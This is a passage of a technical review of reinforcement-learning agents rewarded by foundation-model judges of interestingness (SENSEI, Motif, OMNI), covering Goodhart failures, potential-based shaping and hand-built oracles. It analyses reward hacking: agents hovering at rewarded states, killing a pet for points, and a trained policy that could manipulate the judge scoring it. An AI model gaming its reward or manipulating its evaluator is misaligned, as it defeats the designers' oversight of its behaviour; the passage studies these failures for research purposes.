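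*Regressional* failure comes from noise in the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height only partly predicts ability, so the tallest players are not as good as their height suggests. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random error, and choosing the highest scores also selects for large errors. Suppose real interest and the errors are both normally distributed with the same spread. Then a scene that scores two points above the mean is, on average, only one point more interesting than usual.

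This describes random mistakes by the judge and by the reward model that imitates it. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid the effect, although in their model high-scoring choices are still better than average. A learned reward adds a further problem, because a reward model that overrates one arm position does so on every visit, and the agent can keep going back.

*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation reaches conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the measure was an approximation, and the terms it left out become important. In other cases the new conditions change how the measure behaves, as when a wind gauge reads too low because the wind exceeds what it was designed for. This can happen in the step from the judge to the reward model, because SENSEI's reward model learns mostly from images of an arm stretching and then has to score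 whatever a more capable agent does. It can also happen when scores are added up over an episode. In ordinary play, an agent that spends more time near the chest probably opens it more often, but this may not hold for an agent that maximises its time there. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

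In *causal* failure, the measure correlates with the goal, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. For example, a teacher can raise test scores by altering them, without teaching the students anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a subtler case with language models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model could learn to score answers by their length. A system trained on that reward would write longer answers that were no better. A high interestingness return can likewise correlate with success at the task without causing it. Good *NetHack* players open many doors and also get far into the dungeon, but an agent that opens doors for the reward might never go through them.

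*Adversarial* failure occurs when someone with different goals responds to the measure. In the usual, possibly untrue, story, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the payment. The judge's verdicts are vulnerable to this kind of failure when the system being judged can influence them. In SENSEI's main experiments and in Motif, the judge labelled recordings of agents that had not been trained on its verdicts, so the recorded behaviour had not been shaped to win its approval. ONI's judge labels messages from an agent that is being trained on those labels, so the risk is greater.

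It is not always clear what counts as adversarial, however. Manheim and Garrabrant include responses to incentives, and any reinforcement learning agent responds to an incentive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term only for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Such manipulation was not expected from the models tested, and the paper warns that its results might not hold for models capable of it.

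The harm from such failures depends partly on how large the rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the error distribution. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and optimising the measure harder can harm the goal.

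This suggests a possible advantage for ONI's yes-or-no reward, which can overrate a single message by at most 1, while a pairwise reward model has no such limit. But the errors can still add up without limit if the agent can collect the same mistaken reward repeatedly.

### Three uses of an interestingness reward

SENSEI explores without being given a task, but its reward can still diverge from the intended task, which is to be ready for tasks that nobody has named yet. Sancaktar and colleagues assume that the environment contains one or more tasks, each with its own reward, and that the agent ignores those rewards while it explores. They argue for focusing on the drawer and the objects because future tasks will probably involve them. Divergence is harder to measure in this setting because someone has to choose the later tasks, but it can still happen when an agent spends a million steps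 on things that help with none of them.

The objection holds for a designer who wants interesting behaviour for its own sake. There is then no further task to succeed at, so the step from return to success no longer applies. The other three steps can still fail: the judge's ratings can differ from what people find interesting, the reward model can differ from the judge's ratings, and the agent can earn a high return through dull behaviour.

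More often, the designer ultimately wants something else, and the harm an error does depends on how the reward is used. Suppose a reward model overrates the sight of the gripper resting on the drawer handle. If interest is the agent's only objective, the finished agent may rest its gripper there. If the designer adds interest to a task reward, the agent will leave the drawer shut whenever resting on the handle earns more than opening it. If the designer uses interest only to gather experience and then trains the agent on the task alone, the error wastes some steps, but resting on the handle earns nothing once task training begins.

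SENSEI's MiniHack test is of this last kind. After 500,000 steps of exploration, the researchers gave the agent's world model to Dreamer, which learned a new policy from the task's reward: 1 for reaching the staircase or opening the chest, and a penalty of 0.01 for any action that didn't change the screen. The interestingness scores could affect what the world model learned to represent only through the experience the agent collected, because the researchers blocked the training signal that would have come from the part of the network that predicts the scores.

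Averaged over ten runs, SENSEI's world model led to the fastest learning in both levels. Plan2Explore's world model, built with the same amount of exploration, did not consistently beat Dreamer learning from scratch. The researchers attribute this to SENSEI's greater experience of important events, such as opening the chest. They also tested PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns without a world model. In the level with the locked door, PPO needed more than 20 million steps to solve the task consistently, and Sancaktar and colleagues estimated SENSEI's advantage there at roughly a factor of 100. In the chest level, PPO first succeeded early but took longer to become reliable.

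The comparison with Plan2Explore is the most informative about the interestingness reward, since PPO and Dreamer from scratch had no exploration phase. It is not quite even, because SENSEI's reward model was trained on images that Plan2Explore had collected over another 500,000 steps. The whole process therefore used about a million steps before task training began. The tasks also suited the judge's prompt, which emphasized finding items, since both levels require the agent to find a key. The reward might have helped much less on a task that depended on something the judge rated as uninteresting.

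Training on the task afterwards can't undo every error made during exploration. If the agent circles the chest without ever opening it, the world model learns the way there but not what opening the chest does, and the agent has to discover that during task training. Exploration can also do direct harm. A simulated arm can knock a block off the table repeatedly without damage, but a real robot that gets too much reward for collisions could break something before task training starts.

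### When interest works better than the score

Motif is the clearest case of a proxy helping. Over ten runs, the agent trained only on the interestingness reward scored higher on average than the one trained on *NetHack*'s score. Klissarov and colleagues knew of no earlier deep reinforcement learning agent that had done this in a complex game whose own rewards were fairly frequent.

No policy can score higher than the one that maximises the score, but training rarely finds that policy. A reward determines which policy is best, and it also provides the feedback that guides the agent as it learns. The score can be a poor guide to the policy that maximises it. An interestingness reward can therefore guide the agent to a higher-scoring policy than it would otherwise have found, even if the policy that maximises the interestingness reward is not the one that scores best.

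In *NetHack*, training an agent on the game's score seems to have led it into a poor strategy. The score gives points for reaching a new dungeon level and for the gold found there, so the agent went down as fast as it could. Deeper levels have more dangerous monsters, and the agent arrived without enough experience to fight them. The agent trained on interest killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and stayed alive longer. It scored higher because it survived, although the score doesn't reward survival directly.

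Early feedback from events such as an opening door also helped. The researchers compare Motif's reward to a *value function*, which estimates how much future reward an agent can expect from its current situation. Llama 2's training data contained enough about *NetHack* for the model to supply a rough estimate of this kind. The estimate can be badly wrong in places and still help, as long as it guides the agent in the right direction in the situations that usually come up.

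The score is itself a proxy for playing well, which is another reason for caution about treating it as the standard. Each player starts with a pet that can help in fights. Killing the pet earns points, and it also leaves the player more monsters to kill for points. The agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4 per cent of the time, whereas most human players wouldn't kill theirs unless the game forced them to. The agent trained on interest killed its pet 33.4 per cent of the time, though with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points between runs. On this measure, the score diverged further from good play than the interestingness reward did.

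The result is partly due to the hints in Motif's normal prompt. They instructed the judge to prefer agents that maximise the score, so the judge was partly converting the score into more frequent feedback. But the agent also played well without the hints, so the judge's general knowledge must account for some of the benefit.

Motif's advantage also varied by task. Two harder tasks gave a task reward only when the agent reached the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward never succeeded, with or without a bonus from random network distillation, while Motif made significant progress with the interestingness reward alone. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif learned in fewer steps than the others, but random network distillation had the higher success rate by the end of training.

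## When the agent stays at the interesting state

An agent that maximises interest alone tends to settle at the first interesting thing it finds. Sancaktar and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the information-gain reward from SENSEI, leaving predicted interest as the agent's only reward.

### SENSEI without information gain

In each of the two MiniHack levels, the researchers ran the reduced agent ten times for 500,000 steps. The KeyChest level is a maze of rooms, with the key in one room and the chest in another. The agent picks up the key by stepping on it. To open the chest, the agent has to stand next to it with the key and choose a separate "open" action. The episode ends when the chest opens or after 800 steps.

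Without information gain, the agent often carried the key to the chest and then hovered there, opening the chest much less often than the full SENSEI agent did. The level has only five actions (four moves and "open"), so an agent acting at random beside the chest would probably open it before long. The agent had therefore probably tried opening the chest, and training likely made it do so less often because opening it ended the reward.

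In KeyRoom, the level with the locked door, the agent failed at an earlier stage. It often picked up the key but seldom found the door. The room measures 15 squares by 15 and the agent sees only two squares in each direction, so for most of the way from the key to the door it sees only plain floor. The reward model's score rises again at the door, but until the door comes into view the score is about the same everywhere, so an agent that maximises it has little reason to search.

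On the robot desk, three runs of a million steps gave a similar result. Episodes there always last 250 steps, so no action can end an episode early and cut off the reward. The agent still interacted mostly with the buttons, the drawer and the flat block. It mostly ignored the sliding cabinet, the upright block and the ball, which are further from the arm's starting position. Sancaktar and colleagues explain that the agent found high scores close by and then had no incentive to explore further.

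### How hovering adds up

This can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes. An agent standing at the chest with the key is one action away from success, and most people would also find that image more interesting than one of an empty corridor. But the judge only compared pairs of images, so its answers contain no information about how long the agent should stay in a scene. The problem appears when the learning algorithm adds up the scores.

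Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every step beside the chest and arrives with 400 steps left, half of a full episode. With a discount of 0.99, staying until time runs out is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99³⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 98 points

Opening the chest ends the episode, so it would have to earn more than 98 points to be the better choice. A reward model trained on pairs is very unlikely to give a score that high. Under the pairwise formula, a gap of 10 between two scores already means a 99.995 per cent chance that the judge prefers the higher one. Even if the judge always preferred an open chest, widening the gap to 97 would barely reduce the training loss.

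A lower discount factor makes hovering less valuable, but it also reduces the value of every other future reward. At 0.9, hovering is worth 10 points and a reward 100 steps away is worth almost nothing, so the agent would have little reason to fetch a distant key.

The agent's incentive to stay beside the chest also depends on the scores' zero point, which the labels don't determine. If 2 were subtracted from every score, the scores would fit the judge's answers equally well. But the agent would then lose a point for each step beside the chest and more for each step in duller places, so its best policy would be to open the chest as soon as possible. In a game where dying ends the episode, the agent could learn to die quickly after the same subtraction.

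Rewards based on formulas can have the same effect. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of an agent rewarded for accurately predicting its next observation, which may sit in front of a blank wall forever. The wall is predictable and the chest is interesting, so both have the property being rewarded.

One precaution is to let the episode continue after the agent succeeds, as Klissarov and colleagues did when they trained agents on interest alone. In KeyChest, opening the chest would then no longer stop the agent from collecting more reward, but the agent would still need some reason to open it. The change would make no difference on the desk, where nothing ends an episode early.

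### Reducing the reward for staying

If Motif's division by message counts were applied to visits to the chest, 400 steps of hovering would be worth 1 + 0.99/2 + 0.99²/3 + …, or about 4.65 points. Motif actually divides by the cube of the count, which lowers the total to about 1.2.

Suppose opening the chest also earns 1 point. Waiting one more step lowers the value of that point by 0.01, so the agent should stay only while the next visit earns more than 0.01. Dividing by counts therefore makes the hovering temporary. The agent should open the chest after about 100 visits with plain division, and after four with the cube.

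Klissarov and colleagues found that this division was critical to Motif's performance. The judge favoured messages about armour and weapons, since using them is a standard way to get stronger in *NetHack*. But the researchers' version of the scoring task gave the agent no action for using these objects. Without the counts, the agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to do things it could not.

Counting is of little use with camera images, which almost never recur exactly, so SENSEI relies on its switching rule instead. In KeyChest, once the predicted interest is in the top tenth, the weight on interest drops from 1 to 0.25 and the weight on disagreement rises from 0.05 to 1. Hovering then earns a quarter as much interest reward, and the agent gets a bonus for actions whose results its networks predict differently, which at first should include opening the chest. With this rule, SENSEI completed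 both MiniHack levels more often during exploration than Plan2Explore did.

However, the bonus for opening the chest fades as the networks learn what happens. In the example, hovering would still be worth about 25 points at the reduced weight, so a fully trained exploration policy might well return to hovering. This matters less for SENSEI than for a system that deploys its exploration policy, because SENSEI's agent only needs to open the chest often enough for the world model to learn what opening it does.

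The switching rule can also give the agent more reward for a slightly less interesting scene. Suppose that on the desk the threshold is a score of 2. A scene that scores 1.9 gives a reward of 1.9, while one that scores 2.1 gives 0.21 plus whatever disagreement remains. Once the disagreement is low, the first scene gives more reward. The threshold moves with the agent's experience, so it is harder for the agent to settle just below it. Sancaktar and colleagues did not report this behaviour.

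The researchers tried six fixed weightings on the desk, and none consistently matched the switching rule. The agent's behaviour varied greatly between weightings. With larger weights on interest, it interacted mostly with the drawer, the buttons and the flat block, much as it had without information gain.

This is to be expected, because disagreement about the drawer falls as the agent plays with it, while the interest score does not. A mixture of the two that starts balanced therefore shifts towards interest during training.

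The switching rule was less sensitive to its settings. The researchers tested four versions, with thresholds from the 75th to the 85th percentile and, above the threshold, weights on interest from 0.01 to 0.1. All four did at least as well as Plan2Explore, and none collapsed onto a few objects. The comparison somewhat favours the rule because the main version was the best of the four. Three runs per version are also too few to establish small differences. The collapse under large fixed weights is better supported, because the same three kinds of object dominated when the researchers removed information gain.

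### Paying for improvement

A much older method rewards the agent for reaching a better state, but not for staying in one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proposed it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, in response to known failures of *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a task. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe one such failure. Randløv and Alstrøm had rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

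In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how good the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its normal task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent now gets a reward for riding towards the goal and a penalty of about the same size for riding away. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts two kinds of shaping for a walking robot. Direct shaping gives the robot the current value of Φ as a reward at each step, while potential-based shaping rewards an improvement in Φ.

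Over a whole path, almost all the payments cancel. When the agent arrives in a state, that state's potential enters the total with a plus sign. When the agent takes its next step, the same potential enters with a minus sign and, after discounting, exactly the same size. From the first state s₀ to the last state s_T, the discounted total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

so the route between them makes no difference.

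Suppose the potential is the interest score, which is 1 beside the chest and 0 in an empty corridor. The agent gets a reward of 0.99 for walking up to the chest. Each further step there gives 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so the agent no longer gains anything by staying. Walking back into the corridor gives −1, which cancels the reward for arriving once the discount is included.

The designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero so that the potential-based rewards don't favour one ending over another. The agent therefore loses 1 point by opening the chest. It loses the same amount by hovering until time runs out, because the small penalties along the way and the final penalty add up to exactly 1 point after discounting. If the task gives any reward for an open chest, even 0.01, opening it is better than hovering until the end, whereas under the direct reward the task had to give 98.

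Ng and colleagues prove this in general. Potential-based shaping changes the expected return from a given state s by exactly −Φ(s). That amount is the same for every policy, so the policies keep their order and the best one for the task stays the best. The proof doesn't require Φ to be accurate. They also prove that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment in advance. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, a potential-based reward added to a correct task reward is unhackable, because the sum ranks policies in the same order as the task reward.

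This also removes the problem of the missing zero point. Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones changes the individual shaping rewards but not how the policies rank, though it can affect how quickly the agent learns. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit of shaping depends on how the shaping rewards compare with the agent's initial estimates of future reward, and that a well-chosen constant can increase this benefit.

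### Using a model's scores as the potential

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) applies this method to a judge's verdicts. Its system resembles SENSEI's up to the reward model, except that the prompt gives the judge a goal, so the judge compares progress towards a task rather than general interest. The system maps the scores to the range 0 to 0.9 and uses them as the potential. Since reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, a step that reaches the goal and ends the episode would always give a net reward of at least 0.1, so the agent would not be penalised for succeeding.

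They compared this potential-based reward with adding a similar reward model's scores directly to the task reward, in seven simulated robot tasks with five runs each. Adding the scores directly helped about as much as the potential-based reward on two tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave. On three others, which involved a button, a stove burner and a light switch, it interfered with learning, and the agent could settle on a poor policy. On all five of these tasks, an agent with the potential-based reward learned faster than one with only the task reward.

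On the remaining two tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the judge's answers were no better than chance. The potential-based agent still did slightly better than the agent without a judge, while the direct version did worse than both. Müller and Kudenko then replaced the judge with a hand-built oracle for the door task and flipped a fixed share of its labels, with 20 runs at each level of accuracy. Labels that were at least 60 per cent correct sped up learning. Even with every label wrong, the agent eventually learned to open the door, because the task reward still determined the best policy and the agent's ordinary exploration could find it.

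The system keeps collecting labels during training, so its potential changes. Earlier theory shows that the guarantee can survive such changes, and Müller and Kudenko recalculate the stored rewards after each update. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods with changing rewards and concludes that the relationship between how fast the reward changes and how stably the agent learns is still unresolved.

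A guarantee about the best policy also doesn't ensure that the agent will find it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three existing methods for keeping an intrinsic reward from diverting the agent from the task. One gives the reward as usual and subtracts the total on the last step of the episode. Another subtracts each reward after a delay, and the third gradually reduces the intrinsic reward to zero during training. When applied to random network distillation in *Montezuma's Revenge*, none of the three did better than unmodified random network distillation.

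The hovering example suggests one reason why the first of these methods has difficulty with long episodes. The final penalty has to cancel 98 points as valued 400 steps earlier, so with discounting it must exceed 5,000 points in a single step. A learning algorithm has to connect that penalty to behaviour from hundreds of steps before.

Forbes and colleagues propose a less restrictive method. It estimates the future task reward and the future intrinsic reward separately, and adjusts the intrinsic reward only where it would otherwise change which action is best for the task. The method improved on plain random network distillation in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

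### When there is no task reward

The guarantee becomes a limitation in SENSEI, which explores without any task reward. If the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy has the same return from the starting state, −Φ(s₀), so hovering at the chest, opening it and wandering through empty corridors are equally good. The shaping removes the incentive to hover, but it also removes every other lasting incentive that the judge's scores supplied.

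When no behaviour earns a task reward, every policy is optimal for the task, so any method that preserves the set of optimal policies must leave them all equally good. The less restrictive method from Forbes and colleagues has the same limit. An interestingness reward that gives an exploring agent a lasting preference for drawers over empty air has to change which policies are best, and that change also makes hovering possible.

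The scores might still influence the agent for a while. Early in training, the agent receives 0.99 for reaching the chest but has not yet learned about the negative rewards that follow, so it may return to the chest more often than to a corridor. That attraction should disappear as the agent's estimates improve. A temporary attraction could be enough for a system that needs only experience, provided the attraction lasts until the agent has opened the chest a few times.

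Lidayan and colleagues make the attraction depend on what the agent has already found, using a potential that can depend on the agent's entire history, including earlier episodes, as well as its current state. One example is the number of different states the agent has visited. Returning to a familiar state doesn't raise this potential, so the agent earns a positive reward only for reaching somewhere new. They prove that if such a potential never decreases and has an upper limit, the agent can't converge on a policy that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the real one. They also convert a curiosity reward to this form to counter the noisy-TV problem.

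The same idea could apply to interest if the potential counted the different interesting events an agent has produced so far. Reaching the chest with the key would raise it once, opening the chest would raise it again, and hovering would add nothing. Motif could use *NetHack*'s messages to tell events apart, but on the desk the designer would need another way to tell whether two camera images show the same event.

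## The hand-built oracle as an upper bound

An agent can stall beside a chest even when its judge makes no mistakes, so a perfect judge wouldn't remove every problem. To measure how much one would help, SENSEI and OMNI each replaced the foundation model with hand-written rules. Sancaktar and colleagues meant their rules to show "an upper-bound of performance" for SENSEI, free of GPT-4's noise. Correct labels ought to work at least as well as noisy ones, but whether the rules give an upper bound also depends on what they reward and how the researchers measured performance.

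### Rules for an interesting desk

SENSEI's oracle reads the positions and speeds of everything on the desk from the simulator. It counts a state as interesting if at least one of these conditions holds:

- An object is moving. The ball counts only if the gripper is close to it.
- The drawer is open.
- The drawer or the sliding cabinet is still, but the gripper is very close to its handle.
- The upright block or the flat block is still, but the gripper is almost touching it.
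- The two blocks are stacked.

The ball is an exception because no friction slows it down, so one knock could otherwise keep it rolling and make every later state count as interesting. A similar loophole remains for the drawer because it can stay open by itself. If the arm opens the drawer and then pulls back, the rules count every following state as interesting until something shuts it. GPT-4's prompt describes a retracted arm as a sign of a dull image, and many people would probably agree.

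The rules also don't rank one interesting state above another. A gripper resting near the drawer handle counts for as much as an open drawer, so an agent that maximised a perfect copy of these rules could stay near the handle and never open the drawer.

The oracle labels pairs of recorded images in GPT-4's place, and the agent's reward still comes from a model trained on the labels. This step loses some of the oracle's information. The oracle has access to a block's speed, but the reward model receives only one still image, in which a sliding block can look the same as a resting one. The reward model can therefore learn only which images tend to go with movement, such as those with the gripper against a block.

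### Better labels and better recordings

The researchers compared four versions of SENSEI on the desk, with three runs of a million steps each. Three versions learned from Plan2Explore's recordings. The fourth learned from recordings with more complex interactions, made by CEE-US, an earlier system that also explores by seeking information but receives the objects' positions instead of camera images.

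| Labels | Recordings | Threshold for "interesting enough" | Weight on interest above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two cameras | Plan2Explore | 75th percentile | 0.1 |
| GPT-4, one camera | Plan2Explore | 85th percentile | 0.1 |
| Oracle | Plan2Explore | 75th percentile | 0.05 |
| Oracle | CEE-US | 80th percentile | 0.01 |

On average, all four versions interacted with objects more than Plan2Explore did. The two oracle versions interacted most, especially the one with CEE-US recordings. Neither GPT-4 version fully matched the oracle on the same recordings. Sancaktar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 gives a much noisier signal of what is interesting, which is harder for the agent to optimise.

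The recordings also affected which objects the agent played with. When the oracle labelled Plan2Explore's recordings, SENSEI concentrated on the cabinet and the upright block, which Plan2Explore's stretching arm had sometimes moved. When the oracle labelled the CEE-US recordings, SENSEI interacted more with the ball, the flat block and the drawer. Accurate labels therefore didn't make up for narrow recordings, and may even have strengthened the habits in those recordings.

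The oracle did worse with Plan2Explore's recordings than with richer ones, so its result with Plan2Explore's is at most an upper bound on what SENSEI could achieve with those same recordings. The researchers did not test GPT-4's labels on the CEE-US recordings. That combination might have done better than the oracle did with Plan2Explore's recordings, in which case a designer would gain more from better recordings than from a better judge.

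### A list of worthwhile tasks

OMNI's oracle replaces the judge's sorting of the task list. It uses the same weights as the judge's version, 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one, so the two versions differ only in which tasks they label interesting. In Crafter, the simplified *Minecraft*-like game, the 15 tasks Zhang and colleagues had chosen count as interesting and all others count as boring.

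A second oracle covers BabyAI, a small grid world in which the agent follows written instructions. Its 1,364 tasks contain up to five instructions each, such as going to one object and then picking up another. The oracle counts only single-instruction tasks as interesting, because the agents didn't learn even all of those in the training time available. If an agent did master them, this rule would hold it back from longer tasks. OMNI's judge could adjust, because its prompt includes what the agent already does well.

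Zhang and colleagues compared the judge with the oracle at four points in training, using ten runs in each environment. On every measure, all but one of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. In Crafter, with GPT-3 as the judge, the agent averaged a 78 per cent success rate on the 15 interesting tasks, against 52 per cent with learning progress alone. In BabyAI, with GPT-4 as the judge, it learned 8 tasks, against 4 with learning progress alone. Ten runs can't rule out a small advantage for the oracle, but a large one would probably have shown up.

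However, the main Crafter experiment was an easy test for a judge, because the boring tasks only repeated the interesting ones with different numbers. In shorter runs, the researchers replaced GPT-3 with a much simpler method that did about as well. It grouped tasks with similarly worded descriptions and treated tasks in the same group as repeats. So matching the oracle in this setting didn't require much understanding of what people find interesting.

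Two harder versions added other kinds of boring task. One included pairs of tasks joined together, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, and the other included the same tasks in different words, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". Each figure below is the average success rate on interesting tasks, with the number of tasks of any kind that the agent learned to complete at least a fifth of the time in brackets.

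| Added tasks | Learning progress alone | With GPT-3 | With the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined pairs | 40% (67) | 59% (96) | 62% (101) |
| Synonyms | 43% (302) | 56% (307) | 62% (389) |
| Synonyms, after correcting GPT-3's prompt | 43% (302) | 62% (393) | 62% (389) |

With joined pairs, the oracle added 22 percentage points to learning progress and GPT-3 added 19. Some of the remaining differences between the two were statistically significant. The simpler method, based on similarity of wording, did significantly worse than GPT-3 here, so GPT-3's judgement contributed something that similarity of wording could not.

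GPT-3 made a different kind of error with synonyms. It treated "gather wood" as boring for an agent that could already "collect wood", as most people would. But this agent received each task as an unordered set of words and could not tell that the two phrases meant the same thing, so it had to learn each one separately. The oracle counted synonyms of the 15 tasks as interesting. Once the researchers explained the agent's limitation in the prompt, GPT-3 did too, and its disadvantage disappeared.

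The researchers used the oracle to find out why GPT-3 wasn't clearly better than learning progress on the full list. The oracle's advantage over GPT-3 came from knowledge of the agent, which GPT-3 could also use once the prompt included it. In this case the oracle was more useful for diagnosing GPT-3 than for setting an upper bound on its performance.

### What the upper-bound argument needs

The argument for treating the oracle as an upper bound has four premises:

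1. The versions being compared differ only in who supplies the labels.
2. The oracle's labels are correct.
3. More accurate labels lead the agent to score higher.
4. The score measures what the designer wants.

If the first three conditions hold, the judge can't reliably outscore the oracle, and the gap between their scores shows how much the judge's errors reduce performance. We can draw conclusions about the intended task from this result only if the fourth condition also holds.

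On the desk, SENSEI's versions differed not only in their labels but also in their thresholds, weights and reward-model training settings. These other differences probably don't explain the oracle's advantage. When the researchers tried the main GPT-4 version with the thresholds and weights of the other three versions, it did best with its own. The number of labelled pairs is a more serious difference. The two-camera version learned from about 30 per cent fewer pairs, because the researchers had discarded those on which GPT-4's answers disagreed. But the one-camera version kept all its pairs and didn't match the oracle either.

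GPT-4 also benefited from some of the information built into the oracle, because the oracle had helped to select the pairs used in the comparison. Relying on GPT-4 alone could therefore lower performance more than the experiment suggests, unless a larger random sample makes up for it.

The oracle's labels are accurate about whether an object is moving or the gripper is near a handle, but nobody tested whether people would find the same states interesting. People might disagree with the oracle about the open drawer with a retracted arm, for example, so GPT-4's label for such an image isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from the oracle's.

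Accurate labels don't always lead to a higher score, either. The oracle is an upper bound only if no other labels would lead the same learning algorithm to a higher score. Learning algorithms often miss the best policy, which is how Motif's agent could outscore one trained on the game's own score. On the desk, the oracle's agent concentrated on the cabinet and the upright block. A labeller that exaggerated how interesting the ball was would be less accurate, but it might lead to more varied play.

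The largest problem is that the score favours the oracle. The researchers count an interaction with a button, the drawer or the cabinet when its position changes by more than 0.02, and an interaction with a block or the ball when its speed in any direction exceeds 0.02. The oracle's first rule is that moving objects are interesting, so it trains the agent to do almost exactly what the score counts, whereas they asked GPT-4 a broader question about interesting behaviour. If GPT-4 preferred a finished stack of blocks to a block being pushed around, an agent trained on that preference would score lower, even though the preference is reasonable.

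This score is also an imperfect measure of task success. The researchers list 17 tasks, including lifting the blocks and putting them on the shelf, but the oracle's rules cover the outcome of only the drawer and stacking tasks. For the others, the agent gets credit for moving the object or getting close to it, whether or not it finishes the task.

For the sliding cabinet, the rules can favour the wrong behaviour. An arm completes the task by opening the cabinet fully, but once the cabinet is still and the gripper has moved away, the cabinet is no longer a reason to find the scene interesting under the rules. If the arm slides the cabinet back and forth instead, it keeps satisfying the rules and adding to the interaction count.

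Sancaktar and colleagues' chart of task rewards during exploration covers Plan2Explore, SENSEI, SENSEI without information gain, and random network distillation, but not the oracle. The oracle's agent may have completed more tasks than GPT-4's agent, or it may have moved objects more while completing fewer tasks.

The experiment therefore estimates how much object movement SENSEI lost by relying on GPT-4's labels, given Plan2Explore's recordings and the oracle's choice of pairs. It can't measure how far an agent that follows perfect labels would still be from the intended task. OMNI's comparison comes closer to that, because its agent earns rewards for completing tasks and the researchers measured success rates. But the researchers chose the 15 interesting tasks in Crafter themselves, and those tasks define both the oracle and one of the measures.

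### When the oracle loses

Researchers have also used oracles in systems where the judge compares progress towards a stated task. The task gives researchers an independent measure of success, and the oracle, which was supposed to be an upper bound, has sometimes failed.

The clearest case is *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which trains a reward model on a vision-language model's comparisons of images, much as SENSEI does, but with a prompt that asks which image is closer to a goal. For the oracle version, the researchers took the labels from the benchmark's own hand-written reward, which they say "should in theory serve as an oracle and upper bound". Over five runs per task, the judge's version matched the oracle on five of seven tasks, did worse on folding a cloth, and did better on sweeping a cube into a hole. The researchers suspect that the hand-written reward was at fault on the sweeping task, because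 it included a bonus for grasping the cube, which the robot can push into the hole without grasping. The judge's prompt mentioned only the distance between the cube and the hole.

Here the labeller was the main difference between the versions, and the oracle had full access to the simulator. Its labels accurately reflected a reward that didn't quite match the task. SENSEI's oracle could fail in the same way, since it rewards being near a handle as well as using one.

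Müller and Kudenko found something similar with a robot pressing a button. An agent guided by their judge reached the best policy faster than one trained on the human-designed reward, which they had expected to be an upper bound because it used privileged information and was available from the start of training. The human-designed reward directly rewarded the robot for getting closer to the button, which can favour a policy that doesn't complete the task as well as possible. The judge's scores were added as potential-based shaping, which can't change the best policy, so the result reflects the form of the reward as well as the source of the labels.

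The largest reversal comes from *VLM-AR3L* (2026), which compared rewards learned from a judge with hand-written ones on ten tasks. Both reached a perfect success rate on six simpler tasks. The other four were in a version of *Minecraft*. When the task was to milk a cow, the agent succeeded 95 per cent of the time with the learned reward, 38 per cent with a detailed hand-written reward and 37 per cent with a reward for success alone. The last reward specifies the task exactly, so the agent did poorly only because it couldn't learn enough from that reward. On the spider-fighting task, the detailed hand-written reward did better than the learned one, with 99 per cent against 85. Differences on the remaining two tasks were small compared with the variation between three runs.

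The milking result is only partly due to the judge. *VLM-AR3L* also trains a second reward model that compares the current image with one from 16 steps earlier and rewards progress. *RL-VLM-F*, with the same judge but without this second model, succeeded 50 per cent of the time, with large variation between runs.

An oracle is more likely to behave as an upper bound when its rules and the score are based on the same list. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example from the game Crafter. Its system, ELLM, prompts a language model for goals suited to the agent's situation and rewards the agent for achieving them. The oracle instead supplies every goal that is valid and sensible at that moment. The agent trained with the oracle unlocked about 9 of Crafter's achievements per episode, against about 6 for ELLM and fewer than 3 for agents rewarded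 only for novelty.

Bad suggestions don't fully explain even this difference. ELLM checks whether the agent has achieved a goal by comparing the goal's wording with a description of what just happened, whereas the oracle's check is exact. Goals that lacked common sense made up 16 per cent of the language model's suggestions but 32 per cent of the goals the agent was rewarded for.

### How the judge goes wrong

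The effect of a judge's errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose the judge prefers one scene to another, but a random 19 per cent of its answers are reversed. The reward model will still score the preferred scene higher, by about 1.5 points. Random errors shrink the difference between the scores without changing their order, as long as the judge is right more often than wrong and there are enough labels. A systematic error can reverse the order, and more labels then only make the reward model learn the wrong order more reliably.

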